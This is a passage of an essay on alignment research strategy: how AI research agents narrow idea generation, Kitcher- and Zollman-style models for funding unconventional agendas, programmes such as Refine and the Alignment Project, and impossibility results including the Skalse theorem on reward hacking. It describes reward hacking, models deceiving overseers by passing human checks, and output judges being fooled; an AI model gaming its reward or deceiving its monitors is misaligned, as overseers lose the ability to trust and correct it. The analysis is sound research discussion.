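Evidence from other sciences suggests that AI agents mostly accept the research question in front of them and vary how to answer it. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 ideas that AI agents had generated across 12 scientific fields. Each agent started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers, and most could search for more. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Human papers may also keep their predecessors' questions, so the low share of new questions is not a failure in itself.

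Tang and Yang also converted each idea and each human paper into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between them. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, against 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were more alike. The AI ideas were also closer to the five papers they started from, with an average distance of 0.322, against 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they wrote from all five papers, while a human author may have cited one of them in passing.

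Every agent in the study had instructions to be novel, but this did not solve the problem. The prompts for one system, Agent Laboratory, included a request for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Of all the systems, its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers (0.382) but were also the most similar to each other (0.541).

Most of these ideas came from small models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The one large commercial model, GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs. Its ideas were the most alike of any model's, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, so using a stronger model does not seem to solve the problem. None of this was alignment research, and nobody carried out the ideas to see which were good.

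Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that people published in those areas in 2026. The proposals overlapped with the human papers 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with one another.

The agents took up many of the same problems as people but proposed different approaches. In machine learning systems, for example, agents running Llama 4 Scout with assigned topics matched 10% of the human papers on the problem and 0.9% on the approach. Some of that drop is natural because approaches are more specific than problems, and human papers also matched one another less often on the approach (4%) than on the problem (28%). *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports a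 similar pattern for individual papers, with agents recovering the broad problem more reliably than the specific decisions behind the human work.

For an unconventional agenda, AI proposals that differ from what people did could be a good sign. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having eleven reviewers judge 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. AI proposals with no human counterpart scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, against 72 for human papers with no AI counterpart. On average, then, the agents' departures from human work looked like weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. However, reviewers can undervalue unfamiliar work, and most of the models were small or inexpensive.

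The same study tests steering more directly, because some of the agents had assigned topics. With Qwen3.8-27B in machine learning systems, assigned topics raised the diversity of ideas from 32% to 74%, close to the human level of 85%. Overlap with human ideas rose only from 0.95% to 1.38%, compared with 13.56% for people.

Zhong and colleagues also tried giving agents a map of the field instead of a topic. It listed the most common tasks and methods and showed how crowded each one was. In the area of automated research, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on 36 distinct tasks with neither a map nor assigned topics, 39 with the map and 125 with assigned topics. Human papers covered 200. In this test, assigning topics greatly broadened the agents' work and the map barely did, though a map of neglected directions might have worked better than one of popular directions.

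## When is it worth funding unconventional research agendas?

Assigned topics broadened what agents worked on, but someone first has to develop topics worth assigning. For an unconventional agenda, this means paying people to work on an idea that most of their colleagues think is probably wrong. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to work out when this benefits a field.

### Dividing the labour

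Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. Each choice is reasonable, but if the structure can be found only by building toy models, the community never finds it.

Now suppose that 100 alignment researchers can choose between two framings. Framing A has a 0.6 chance of being right and framing B has a 0.2 chance. They can't both be right, and there is a 0.2 chance that neither is. If *n* researchers work on the right framing, they solve the problem with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/20), so the first few add a lot and later ones add less. With *n* researchers on A and the rest on B, the chance of success is

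0.6 × (1 − e^(−*n*/20)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−(100 − *n*)/20)).

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.639 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.672 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.715 |
| 61 | 39 | 0.743 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.734 |

The best split is 61 to 39. Compared with putting everyone on A, it lowers the chance of success through A by only 0.024 and adds 0.172 through B. Kitcher gives a general formula for the best number to put on A:

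*n* = (*kN* + ln *p₁* − ln *p₂*) / 2*k*,

where *N* is the number of researchers, *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances that A and B are right, and *k* is how quickly extra labour pays off (here 1/20). The exact split matters much less than having someone on B. The first ten people there bring about half of the total gain, and an even split is nearly as good as the best one.

A common objection to funding unconventional work is that it dilutes a small field. In the model, splitting the researchers is better than putting everyone on A only if ln(*p₁*/*p₂*) is less than *kN*. In the example these are 1.1 and 5, so the condition holds easily. But it would be better to put everyone on A if the field had only 20 researchers, or if it had 100 and the problem were five times as hard, with a success probability of 1 − e^(−*n*/100). Dilution is a serious worry when a field is small for the difficulty of its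 problem, which may well be true of alignment research before it is automated. The worry fades as automation makes labour more plentiful.

### A hundred times as much labour

Suppose agents now do the work of 10,000 researchers. If all of them work on A, the chance of success is still 0.60, because more effort on a wrong framing doesn't help. If 1% of them move to B, the chance rises to 0.799, and no other split between A and B can raise it above 0.8.

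The remaining 0.2 is the chance that neither framing is right. Suppose a third framing, C, which nobody has yet described, has a 0.1 chance of being right. If someone describes C while the field has only 100 researchers, the best split of researchers across the three framings raises the chance of success from 0.743 to 0.770. With 10,000 researchers, the chance rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Describing C therefore raises the chance of success by nearly four times as much once labour is plentiful.

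This is a strong argument for funding unconventional agendas before alignment research is automated. It also supports Nesov's case for partial progress, since people only have to develop C far enough for agents to take it up.

The gain is smaller if agents would have thought of C themselves, though Tang and Yang's results suggest they often wouldn't. It disappears if nobody assigns agents to C.

The arithmetic also assumes that 10,000 agents are equivalent to 10,000 people who think independently. But agents with the same weights may all miss the same step, so A and B could stay unsolved however many agents work on them. People would then need to work on the listed agendas as well as on new ones.

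### Getting researchers to spread out

Even if a field would benefit from having 39 people on B, each of them might reasonably prefer to work on A. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help. Suppose solving the problem earns a prize, and everyone who worked on the successful framing has an equal chance of winning it. In the example above, researchers who care only about the prize would settle at 85 on A and 15 on B. Each researcher then has about a 0.7% chance of winning in either group, so nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is 0.70, compared with 0.60 if everyone chose the likelier framing.

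Science has a similar prize in the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that this rule allocates effort efficiently among research programmes when a second success would add little to the first. However, *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) describes this interpretation as one in which the rule spreads labour across programmes that already exist. The rule could move researchers from one existing programme to another, but it does less to explain where a new programme would come from.

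Competition for credit can also fail if an agenda needs a critical mass. In another version of Kitcher's model, the chance of success is *p* × (3*x*² − 2*x*³), where *x* is the number of researchers as a fraction of the number the agenda can usefully employ. If that number is 40, ten researchers are about 85 times as likely to succeed as one. A single researcher then has little reason to leave the popular agenda, and a large community can get stuck with everyone on it. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group. A funder could do the same by paying for one team of ten instead of ten people on ten different agendas. But if agents will later supply the critical mass, one person who describes an agenda well may be enough for now.

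Kevin Zollman's models, from 2007 and 2010, add the possibility that researchers abandon a good idea too early because of bad luck. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains them with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the doctors think the new one's rate might be 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug looks better to them, then learns from their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with. If all the doctors give up on the new drug, they stop collecting the evidence that could change their minds.

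Zollman modelled doctors testing a new drug and found that they were slower but more often right when they were arranged in a ring and saw only their neighbours' results than when everyone saw every result. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky batch can lead the whole group to abandon the drug, but in a ring some doctors probably keep testing it. The group benefits from transient diversity, a period in which people pursue different options before they agree.

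Some philosophers took this as a reason for scientists to communicate less. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the ring's advantage mostly disappears. With ten doctors, the advantage is less than two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and zero if it works 52.5% of the time or more. With 100 doctors and a drug that works 50.1% of the time, as in the original simulations, the fully connected group reaches the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring always reaches it, but takes 1,977 rounds.

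This criticism applies to restricting communication, not to funding diverse agendas. Rosenstock and colleagues say that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed, but that there are better ways to get it than restricting communication, such as having some researchers keep investigating the less promising theory. Everyone can then still see all the results. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now concludes that diversity helps with hard problems and does little for easy ones. He also describes exploration as a public good, because the person who explores bears the burden while the whole group benefits. Individuals will therefore tend to explore too little, which is a good reason to fund exploration.

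It is hard to know which of these cases alignment resembles. The differences between agendas are hard to measure, which favours diversity. But a large population of agents that share their results would have much more data, so diversity would matter less for problems that experiments can settle. The results from the directed and undirected teams in the April study are consistent with Zollman's account, but comparing two teams isn't enough to show which conditions matter.

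### Who has to recognise success?

Kitcher assumes that when a method produces an answer, everyone can tell whether it is correct. For choices between theories, he similarly assumes that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true, though he calls this second assumption very optimistic.

In alignment it may be false, because a human simulator looks honest on every question that people can check. The equivalent in Zollman's model would be two drugs that have identical success rates in every trial and differ only afterwards. More trials would not help the doctors, however they communicated. Researchers on framing A could therefore pass all their own tests and wrongly announce success.

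If the people who judge results all hold framing A, they may not recognise a success on framing B. If they accept only half of B's real successes, B contributes half as much, and the field should put fewer people on it unless it can also find better judges. For the same reason, an agenda that nobody outside it can evaluate is a poor investment even if it is right.

However, a rival agenda can be useful without achieving its own goal, for example by producing a test that exposes human simulators. The model leaves this benefit out of B's value. It may be the most valuable thing a minority agenda provides, because premature confidence is one of the main dangers in the field.

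Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that Kitcher's and Strevens's case for competition depends on findings being replicable, but that the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever reports a finding first, systematically discourages researchers from replicating them. If alignment researchers earn credit for announcing a fix and little for showing that it doesn't work, a funder would have to pay for the checking separately.

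### Easy problems and productive mistakes

Wentworth believes alignment research has already narrowed badly. *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's "postmortem", compares most researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's explanation is mainly selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises she has made no headway, and moves to another field. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces something modest, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something but can hardly measure whether it helps. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob, even if nobody decided that his problem was more important.

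Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A newcomer starts to think about the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to approach it, turns to something easier, and justifies the choice later. A company's choice of experts may also be biased, because its chief executive will prefer the theory of alignment most compatible with building AI quickly.

The selection argument is persuasive as a mechanism but doesn't show that this selection has happened. Wentworth mostly assumes the narrowing, linking to other posts for the argument, and admits that the model allows for the easy problems being the right ones. Critics replied that researchers gain status by pointing out new difficulties, and that the move towards experiments was a sensible response to how AI had developed. Bob's work on debate is also a questionable example of a distraction, since Carlsmith's plan relies on experiments with debate.

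If Wentworth is right about selection, automation could make the problem worse. Agents can quickly produce the kind of results that kept Bob funded, and a company can easily count those results when deciding which agents get more compute. Alice's months without visible results would look like a failed run. A funder who wants to counteract this has to pay for some work that shows nothing for a long time, and needs a way to tell Alice from someone who is just stuck.

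Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. In Wentworth's experience, those who find a way to work on the hard problems have roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD, while the field has mostly recruited ordinary science undergraduates through student clubs. Wentworth also wants the recruits to form a community largely separate from the existing one, so that they don't pick up its habits. This is like cutting the links between two groups of doctors in Zollman's model, and it carries the same risk that each group learns too slowly from the other.

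Adam Shimi, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), would not bet on any current alignment proposal but wants more work on many of them. Shimi argues that science usually advances through ideas that are mostly wrong but contain something useful. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi names a doubt about each of seven alignment agendas, then describes what it has contributed anyway. For instance, the report on latent knowledge by Christiano and colleagues prompted people either to work on the problem or to explain precisely why they thought it impossible or incomplete.

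Shimi and Wentworth disagree about what the field lacks. Wentworth wants more people with exceptional technical skill. Shimi thinks that each researcher is good at drawing out certain kinds of evidence, and that more work from the same angle soon brings diminishing returns. On this view, ten copies of the best researcher would be worse than ten different good ones. Shimi argues that Einstein was a weaker mathematician than Poincaré but noticed what the known physics implied. A company that automates research by training its agents to imitate one outstanding researcher would get something close to the ten copies.

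The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look because Shimi chose them from ideas that proved useful, and admits that most odd ideas will turn out to be garbage. To know how many unpromising agendas deserve funding, one would also need to count those that took years of work and contributed nothing.

### What happened when people tried

Shimi's next project, Refine, gives a little evidence about how hard it is to produce new agendas on purpose. The AI company Conjecture set it up as an incubator for researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Conjecture's reasons, given in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), were that the field needed far more conceptual approaches and that the available mentors steered newcomers towards a few existing ones.

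According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the five participants ended up with an unconventional research agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five valued the programme, and together they published about 25 posts on a forum for alignment research.

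The retrospective first blames recruitment. Refine advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in AI risk already used, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. It also could have selected participants more strictly for their ability to generate ideas and work alone, and taught them the state of the field sooner. The retrospective also questions the goal itself, because creating new researchers in the hope that they will find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to somebody else.

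Refine's result is a reason not to assume that funding "new agendas" will produce them, especially if applicants come from the same places as before. But Refine had five participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that incubators fail.

AE Studio, a software company, looks for overlooked ideas rather than training people to come up with them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes the work as finding good but neglected ideas that can be tested in practice and building prototypes, often by lending engineers to theorists. It estimates that the equivalent of about 15 full-time staff work on this.

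Self-other overlap, one of AE Studio's ideas, trains a model so that its internal activity when processing information about itself resembles its activity when processing information about others. The reasoning is that deception requires a model to represent its own beliefs separately from the beliefs it induces in someone else, so blurring that distinction should make deception harder. The method is unusual, but reducing deception is a familiar goal in alignment research. If a model trained this way lied less on a benchmark, researchers would still need to find out whether it had become honest in cases they could not check.

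AE Studio looks especially for "negative alignment taxes". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, and the tax is negative if the safer system also performs better. This is a clever way to improve uptake, since companies would want to use such methods anyway. But for the same reason, someone at a company, or an AI agent, is more likely to have found them without AE Studio. The filter also excludes agendas that offer no near-term gain in performance, including most work on agent foundations.

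Some neglected ideas could do harm. AE Studio has considered brain-computer interfaces, which might help people convey to an AI system what they want, but it has acknowledged that the same technology could help AI systems manipulate people. Its staff have also conceded that some approaches are neglected for good reason.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute runs a much larger effort called the Alignment Project. The fund has over £27 million and is backed by governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It offers up to £1 million per project, and occasionally more.

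The Alignment Project launched with over £15 million and an explicit plan to broaden the field. It said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its agenda lists questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a specialist in cryptography or cognitive science can go straight to the relevant part. This addresses the recruitment problem that Refine ran into, since people who have never read an alignment forum can see what their expertise might contribute.

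The launch announcement also shows how a funder's interests can shape a broad agenda. Many of its alignment questions concerned debate and related ways of supervising capable systems, because the institute's teams and collaborators had worked on those topics. The institute cautioned applicants not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance and promised to develop the other areas. A person might take that advice, but an automated researcher that draws its ideas from the published agenda would still find much more to work with on debate.

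OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that companies like OpenAI are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute, while independent researchers can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It argues that such "uncorrelated work" would be especially valuable if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances. Similar reasoning supports the 61 to 39 split, because an agenda adds most when it can succeed in cases where the leading one fails.

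OpenAI's grant does less for unconventional research than the argument behind it suggests. It pays for more of the projects that the fund's reviewers had already approved, typically at £50,000 to £1 million each. OpenAI did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, which protects the fund's independence. That matters if Wentworth is right that companies prefer convenient theories of alignment. But it also means the grant helps an unconventional agenda only if the reviewers had approved it and lacked the money to fund it.

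### Judging unfamiliar proposals

Critics of funding unconventional agendas can reasonably say that most proposals will be weak. Refine's results suggest this, as do the low scores that reviewers gave to AI proposals with no human counterpart in the study by Zhong and colleagues. But in the worked example, even a weak agenda can be worth staffing. With 100 researchers, B would be worth staffing if it had more than about a 0.4% chance of being right, because the hundredth person on A adds so little.

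That threshold should not reassure funders much. Hundreds of ideas might seem to have a 1% chance, but they can't all have one, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and nobody can tell 1% from 0.1% by reading a proposal. The calculation also assumes that a wrong agenda wastes only the labour spent on it. The harm is far greater if the agenda entrenches a flawed theory, as Charbel-Raphaël warned.

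Reviewers are likely to prefer proposals that look safe and familiar, and they may reject a good agenda because of what makes it unconventional. Often the only experts available to review it work on the dominant agenda. One remedy is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject proposals that are clearly unsound, fund the few that are outstanding, and draw lots among the rest. A lottery makes sense when competent people disagree about which ideas are promising and there is time to explore, but it can't add variety if the applications are all alike.

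Funders could also judge an agenda in stages. A small first grant might pay for a clear account of the framing and of what evidence would count against it, plus one piece of work that an outsider can check. This suits framing C, since a modest investment in describing it could put a new option on the list. But staged funding favours agendas that produce early results, so Alice might still lose her funding to Bob.

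A portfolio can also look diverse but contain only one framing. The Alignment Project invites many disciplines, but its *Our priority research areas* requires every project to address either preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or designing systems that don't attempt them. These challenges are broad, and a new discipline can bring a new framing. An economist, for example, might treat an AI system as an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. But both challenges locate the danger in what an AI system tries to do. Shimi praised, among other agendas, Andrew Critch's work on how competitive pressure between many AI systems and institutions could lead to disaster, and a project on that would fit awkwardly under either challenge.

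Funding ten methods for the same target reduces the risk from any one method failing, but in the worked example all ten count as work on A, so they fail together if A is wrong. A funder could check whether a proposal departs from the existing framing by asking applicants to describe a system that would pass the leading agenda's tests but be unsafe according to their own agenda. Researchers who study latent knowledge can answer with the human simulator. Applicants who have no answer may still have a good project, but it is probably a new method within the existing framing.

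## How does an impossibility proof differ from an abandoned attempt?

Many unconventional proposals resemble something that researchers gave up on. Before a funder or an automated researcher rejects a proposal for that reason, it helps to know whether someone proved that the earlier approach can't work or a team just stopped working on it.

An impossibility result is a proof that no method meeting conditions *C* can achieve goal *G*. In the theorem by Friedl and colleagues about latent knowledge, *G* is being certain of producing an honest system, and *C* is relying on feedback about behaviour alone. Such a proof covers every method that meets *C*, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so a later researcher can skip them all. To reopen the question, someone has to try a method that breaks *C*, settle for a weaker goal, or find an error in the proof.

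In an abandoned attempt, a team with particular skills, tools and money stops pursuing an approach without proving that it can't work. How much the failure counts against the approach depends on how likely the team was to succeed if the approach was workable. Suppose there is initially a 30% chance that it is. If the team had a 90% chance of making a workable approach succeed, its failure lowers that 30% to about 4%. If the team had only a 20% chance, its failure lowers it only to about 26%. In the second case, better tools, lower costs or more skilled researchers can justify another try.

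### A theorem about reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a numerical reward. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy for it. Reward hacking occurs when the system earns more proxy reward by doing worse at what the developers wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues worked out when this is possible.

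A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let *J₁*(*π*) be the true reward that policy *π* earns on average, and *J₂*(*π*) the proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies *π* and *π′* such that

*J₁*(*π*) < *J₁*(*π′*) and *J₂*(*π*) > *J₂*(*π′*).

A true reward and a proxy form a hackable pair if they rank two policies in opposite orders, and an unhackable pair if no such policies exist. A pair can be unhackable for uninteresting reasons, because one reward function gives every policy the same score or because both rank all the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other pairs are unhackable.

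One of their examples is a household robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. Here are three things the robot could do:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have different ties but never rank two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable on this set. The same holds for all eight combinations of rooms.

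Now let the robot flip a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Flipping the coin earns 0.5 on average in both columns. A robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to flipping the coin raises its proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and halves its true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

The theorem generalises this to the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, where only the uninteresting cases are unhackable. The proof is simplest for a system that can pick a policy at random and stick to it. If a pair is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. Mixing the two in different proportions gives every level of reward in between. Any other policy therefore earns the same true reward as one mixture and the same proxy reward as another. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them scores higher than the policy on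 one measure and lower on the other, which would make the pair hackable. In the cleaning example, cleaning the kitchen matches "always the attic" on true reward and "always nothing" on proxy reward, and the coin flip is halfway between. In an unhackable pair, each policy's two mixtures must therefore be the same, so both measures rank all the policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds even if the system uses only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

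But if the set of policies is finite and the policies don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one interesting unhackable proxy. One such set is the policies that never act at random in a finite environment. The choice of proxies can be limited, though. In a tiny environment with two states and two actions, there are four such policies, and a proxy can treat only one pair of them as equal without treating all four as equal. A change in the owner's values can also make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 per room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot can earn more proxy reward by cleaning the other two rooms than by cleaning the kitchen, even though the owner values those two rooms at only 2.5.

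Another way around the impossibility result is to use a weaker definition. Skalse and colleagues admit that theirs is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker one for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hacked if the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the reward function its method produces can't be hacked in this sense.

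This result guarantees only that full optimisation leaves the developer no worse off than before. The proxy can still rank some policies wrongly, so the result doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem. A later researcher can safely stop looking for an interesting proxy that is unhackable over all policies, but has no reason to give up on learned rewards. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

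### Inferring what people want

Developers could have an AI system work out what people want by watching what they do, instead of writing a reward function. People make mistakes, so the system would have to infer both their preferences and how well they act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and act rationally, or may hate coffee and always act against their own goals.

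Scientists normally deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the preferences and the way the person acts on them adds almost nothing to that length, so the explanation that the person hates coffee is about as simple as the explanation that they love it. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person has no preferences and just happens to behave this way, are close to the simplest possible.

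Dropping the condition that the system learns from behaviour alone reopens the question. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest building in "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

Part of the argument is unproven. The conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires the sensible explanation to be more complicated than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann state only as a conjecture. They support it partly by noting that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method, evidence they call indicative but not conclusive. The impossibility paper therefore relies partly on a history of abandoned attempts, which a summary that recorded only "proved impossible" would omit.

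### Is alignment itself impossible?

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make the far broader claim that perfect alignment of AI agents is mathematically unattainable. They recommend cultivating many competing AI systems with different goals, so that none can dominate. If they are right, efforts to guarantee alignment cannot succeed.

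The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) assumes that a sufficiently general AI system is computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program given enough time and memory. Its informal argument is that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, such a system will meet true statements it can't prove. It will then have to rely on heuristics, with results that nobody can fully predict, and any system that people build to constrain it will have the same limitation. The formal proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

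Real computers don't meet the universality condition exactly, because their memory is finite. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can decide, for every possible AI model, whether the model's outputs will always meet a given standard. If such a verifier existed, someone could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This impossibility doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks, which do a fixed amount of computation and then stop, so a verifier could in principle test one on every possible input.

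This is infeasible in practice, because a prompt of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ different prompts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly finds that for a fixed finite system the question is decidable but, in the worst case, computationally intractable. An agent that runs a model in a loop may never stop, but Melo and colleagues' own preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), notes that limiting the number of steps removes this problem.

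More importantly, "no method can verify every system" does not imply "every system will be misaligned". No program can determine for every possible program whether it will stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. An unpredictable system isn't necessarily misaligned either. People can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, but they can make sure that it plays only legal ones. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from components with proven properties, or checking each output with a judge and replacing any that fail with a safe default. The check is only as reliable as the judge, and a judge given only the camera footage from the diamond vault would approve a convincing fake.

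*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is also pessimistic about alignment, but concedes that impossibility proofs don't make every restricted system hard to verify. These proofs give researchers good reason to stop looking for a test that certifies any AI system in any situation, but not to give up on aligning a particular system whose design its developers control.

### MIRI's unpublished research

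The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment, provides a clear case of an abandoned attempt. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*, MIRI announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the new directions only in outline. Researchers were looking for something transparent and easy to align from the start to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains nearly all modern AI. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, and to experiment with deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computational environment. Executive director Nate Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

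Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was speed, since MIRI thought advanced AI might arrive before work at this pace could produce useful results. Many of the staff, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and some stayed on to try to rescue the project.

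By then MIRI was keeping most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. MIRI had given several reasons for this in 2018:

- Writing for outsiders took time away from research, and MIRI was in a hurry.
- Early ideas would be of little use to others. MIRI compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the physics into a few equations.
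- A better theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it was hard to tell in advance which insights would do so.
- Researchers reported thinking more freely when they didn't have to worry about whether each idea was safe to share.

MIRI expected this to reduce outside feedback and collaborations, and to make recruitment and fundraising harder. Its list of drawbacks didn't include what would happen if the research failed.

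Outsiders have since complained that MIRI never published a detailed account of why its work failed, so nobody else can check its conclusions or learn from its mistakes. Secrecy may also have discouraged people from trying unusual ideas, since they couldn't rule out that MIRI had already tried them and failed. In the arithmetic above, a reader can't tell whether MIRI's chance of success, if the theory was workable, was nearer 90% or 20%, and so can learn little about the theory from the failure.

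MIRI's agent foundations team has also ended, but it left much more behind. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee referred to the team in the past tense and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Anyone can pick up the agent foundations work from its published papers, which include a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Someone resuming the directions begun in 2017 would have little more than the themes to work from.

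### What to record, and what automation changes

A useful record of an impossibility result has to state the goal and every condition precisely, separate what is proved from what is conjectured, and note which conditions real systems meet. A record of Skalse and colleagues' theorem, for example, has to specify the set of policies. A summary such as "reward hacking is unavoidable" would steer an automated researcher away from restricted sets of policies and weaker definitions, where solutions exist.

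The record of an abandoned attempt needs different information: what the team built, how much time and skill went into it, what the team observed before stopping, which causes of failure it considered likely, and what would have made it continue. MIRI was candid about its uncertainty over the cause, but without the technical details nobody else can narrow it down.

AI agents may check an impossibility proof, search for conditions worth dropping, or settle a conjecture such as Armstrong and Mindermann's, but if the proof is correct, more labour won't produce a method that it rules out. Abandoned attempts, by contrast, often ended because people lacked time or skill. A declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), states that AI can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. A team that gave up because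 the mathematics was too hard might decide differently today.

In the earlier example, a team failed after starting with a 20% chance of success if its approach was workable. A new attempt with the same odds has about a 5% chance of success. If agents raise the chance of success with a workable approach to 80%, the new attempt has about a 20% chance.

MIRI's project is a plausible candidate for such a reassessment, because slowness was one reason for stopping. In 2018 MIRI believed that good engineers could speed up the work, whereas earlier progress had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician. Agents can now do plenty of engineering, which would reveal any flaw in the theory sooner but not fix it. They may help less with deciding whether a new foundation for AI is any good, since MIRI judged its progress mostly by abstract argument and had few concrete demonstrations.

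Automation also weakens one of MIRI's reasons for secrecy, because rough notes that would waste a busy scientist's time may be worth giving to an agent that can read hundreds of pages quickly. The worry about helping people build more powerful AI remains, and may be stronger because agents could use the notes for that too. MIRI's policy allowed it to share findings privately with selected groups, so MIRI could let trusted researchers run agents on the notes while keeping them unpublished.

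## What have published counterexamples to alignment schemes achieved?

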